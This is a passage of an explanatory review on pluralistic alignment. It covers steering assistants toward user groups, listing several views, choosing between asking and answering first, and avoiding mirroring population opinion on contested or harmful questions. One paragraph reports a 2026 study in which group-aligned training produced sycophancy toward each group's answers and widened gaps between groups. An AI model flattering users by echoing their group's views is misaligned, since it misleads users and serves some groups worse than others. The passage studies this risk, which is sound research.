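Steering is difficult because the assistant has to know which response each user prefers. If it guesses correctly with probability a, the average score is 1 + 4a. Always giving X is right for 60% of users, so steering scores higher only if a is above 0.6. Guesses from demographic traits may not be that accurate, since those traits predict individual judgments poorly. A setting where users choose short or long answers should easily be accurate enough.

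Users also belong to several groups at once, such as students, beginners and people who like brevity. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, and learning from each separately would leave very little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one mixture of responses for each group and combines the mixtures of the groups a user belongs to, so each vote provides data for every group the voter is in. The algorithm's guarantee for a group still depends on the expected number of voters from that group, so a group that makes up 2% of users needs ten times as many votes in total as one that makes up 20%.

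Steering may not help everyone equally. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to match particular groups and checked how often their top answer was the group's most common one. Every group's fit improved, and the models moved towards their own group's answers and away from other groups'. But for all five traits used to define the groups, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups also grew.

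The *Roadmap* warns that steering an assistant toward a broadly defined group can reduce the group's members to a stereotype. That risk is small for a specific preference, such as "prefers short answers", and much larger for a demographic group, such as "woman over 60". Developers also have to decide which perspectives an assistant may adopt.

### Showing several views

An assistant that doesn't know what the user wants can offer both X and Z and let the user pick. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests this for open-ended advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming. The system could query each reward function's policy, then list the answers or combine them into one. For personal assistants, the paper suggests picking the policy that best fits the user's stated preference. For creative work such as stories and image generation, where variety is valuable in itself,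 it recommends sampling policies in proportion to their weights.

Listing the answers works well when they differ in content. In an example from Chua and colleagues, someone asks when Malaysia became independent. An assistant can say that the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia was formed in 1963. Listing works less well when the answers differ in length, because a person who wanted one sentence has to read or skip a long plan. The assistant would mostly solve this by giving the short answer first and offering the plan.

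Giving a cautious, centrist answer is different from covering several views, because such an answer can leave out most of what people think. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models which covered more legitimate viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

Earlier systems produced such answers by having one model summarise text from several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. There is still little research on this mode. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by mode and by the population they tried to represent, which gave 38 entries. Only four were about covering several views, and none of those checked coverage separately for countries or subgroups.

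### Asking first or answering first

Asking "Short or detailed?" would also get every user a 5, minus a penalty for the inconvenience of answering. Guessing X gives an average of 3.4, so asking is better on average if the penalty is less than 1.6 points. If 90% of people wanted X, that threshold would fall to 0.4. Only the minority benefits from being asked, because people who want X would have received it without answering a question. If the assistant remembers the reply, it can use it for many later requests without asking again.

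Berant and colleagues trained an assistant to choose among guessing, listing several answers and asking. Its reward was

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words)

where α and β are costs that the assistant receives with each request. If asking raises the expected accuracy by δ, it pays when δ is greater than α. Listing pays when δ is greater than β times the number of extra words. With a gain of 1.6 points and a cost of 0.01 per word, for example, adding a second answer of 150 words is just worth it, and adding one of 200 words isn't. The costs depend on the situation. Long lists are awkward on a small screen or in a spoken conversation, and some users dislike extra turns.

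Models that were only told about the costs largely failed to adapt to them. Trained models adapted, even to costs that weren't in their training, and were more accurate. The test questions were ambiguous, but each had a right answer once the meaning was clear. For example, the number of national basketball championships Louisville has won depends on whether the user means the men's or the women's team. A second model played the user, always with a definite intended meaning. Real people may not know how much detail they want until they see an answer.

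Another possibility is to answer first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that estimates how much a question would help compared with acting and receiving a correction. In tests on ambiguous questions and on household tasks that had to fit a person's preferences, it did better than other approaches while asking fewer questions. The five raters show why. Everyone pays the cost q of a question, but only the 40% who dislike X pay the cost c of a correction. Answering with X first is cheaper whenever

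0.4 × c < q

so if a question and a correction are equally annoying, the assistant should answer. The sum changes when a mistake is hard to undo. OpenAI's guidance for its models, as *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces it, made the same distinction. It warned that trivial questions waste the user's time, and that a wrong assumption can be costly in cases such as a financial transaction or a text for a spouse that goes to an ex. Otherwise, the assistant should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help.

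### When an assistant should not mirror the population

Sampling answers to match the population is a reasonable way to vary stories or recipes, but on contested political questions it means each user hears one side at random. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. An assistant that sampled from these views would argue for each side to about half of its users. Each user would see only one answer and couldn't tell that there was another. Describing both positions, with their levels of support, gives everyone the same information.

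Popularity is also no evidence that an answer is harmless or true. The *Roadmap* points out that a model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. If 5% of people would encourage a dangerous diet, so would 5% of the model's answers. The model would repeat people's factual errors in the same way. Presenting every view can create false balance, where a fringe claim looks as well supported as an established one. The *Roadmap* suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but notes that language models have been poor at this.

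A developer can combine rules to handle harm and taste separately. The first step would remove any response that even a small share of raters consider harmful, as the low-quantile rule does. The second would choose among the remaining responses by average score, by sampling or by asking the user. This requires separate ratings for harm and preference, because a single score of 1 could mean "dangerous" or just "too long". Someone must also set the threshold for harm and decide which views are reasonable enough to show. If these limits are too narrow, the first step will exclude legitimate minority views.
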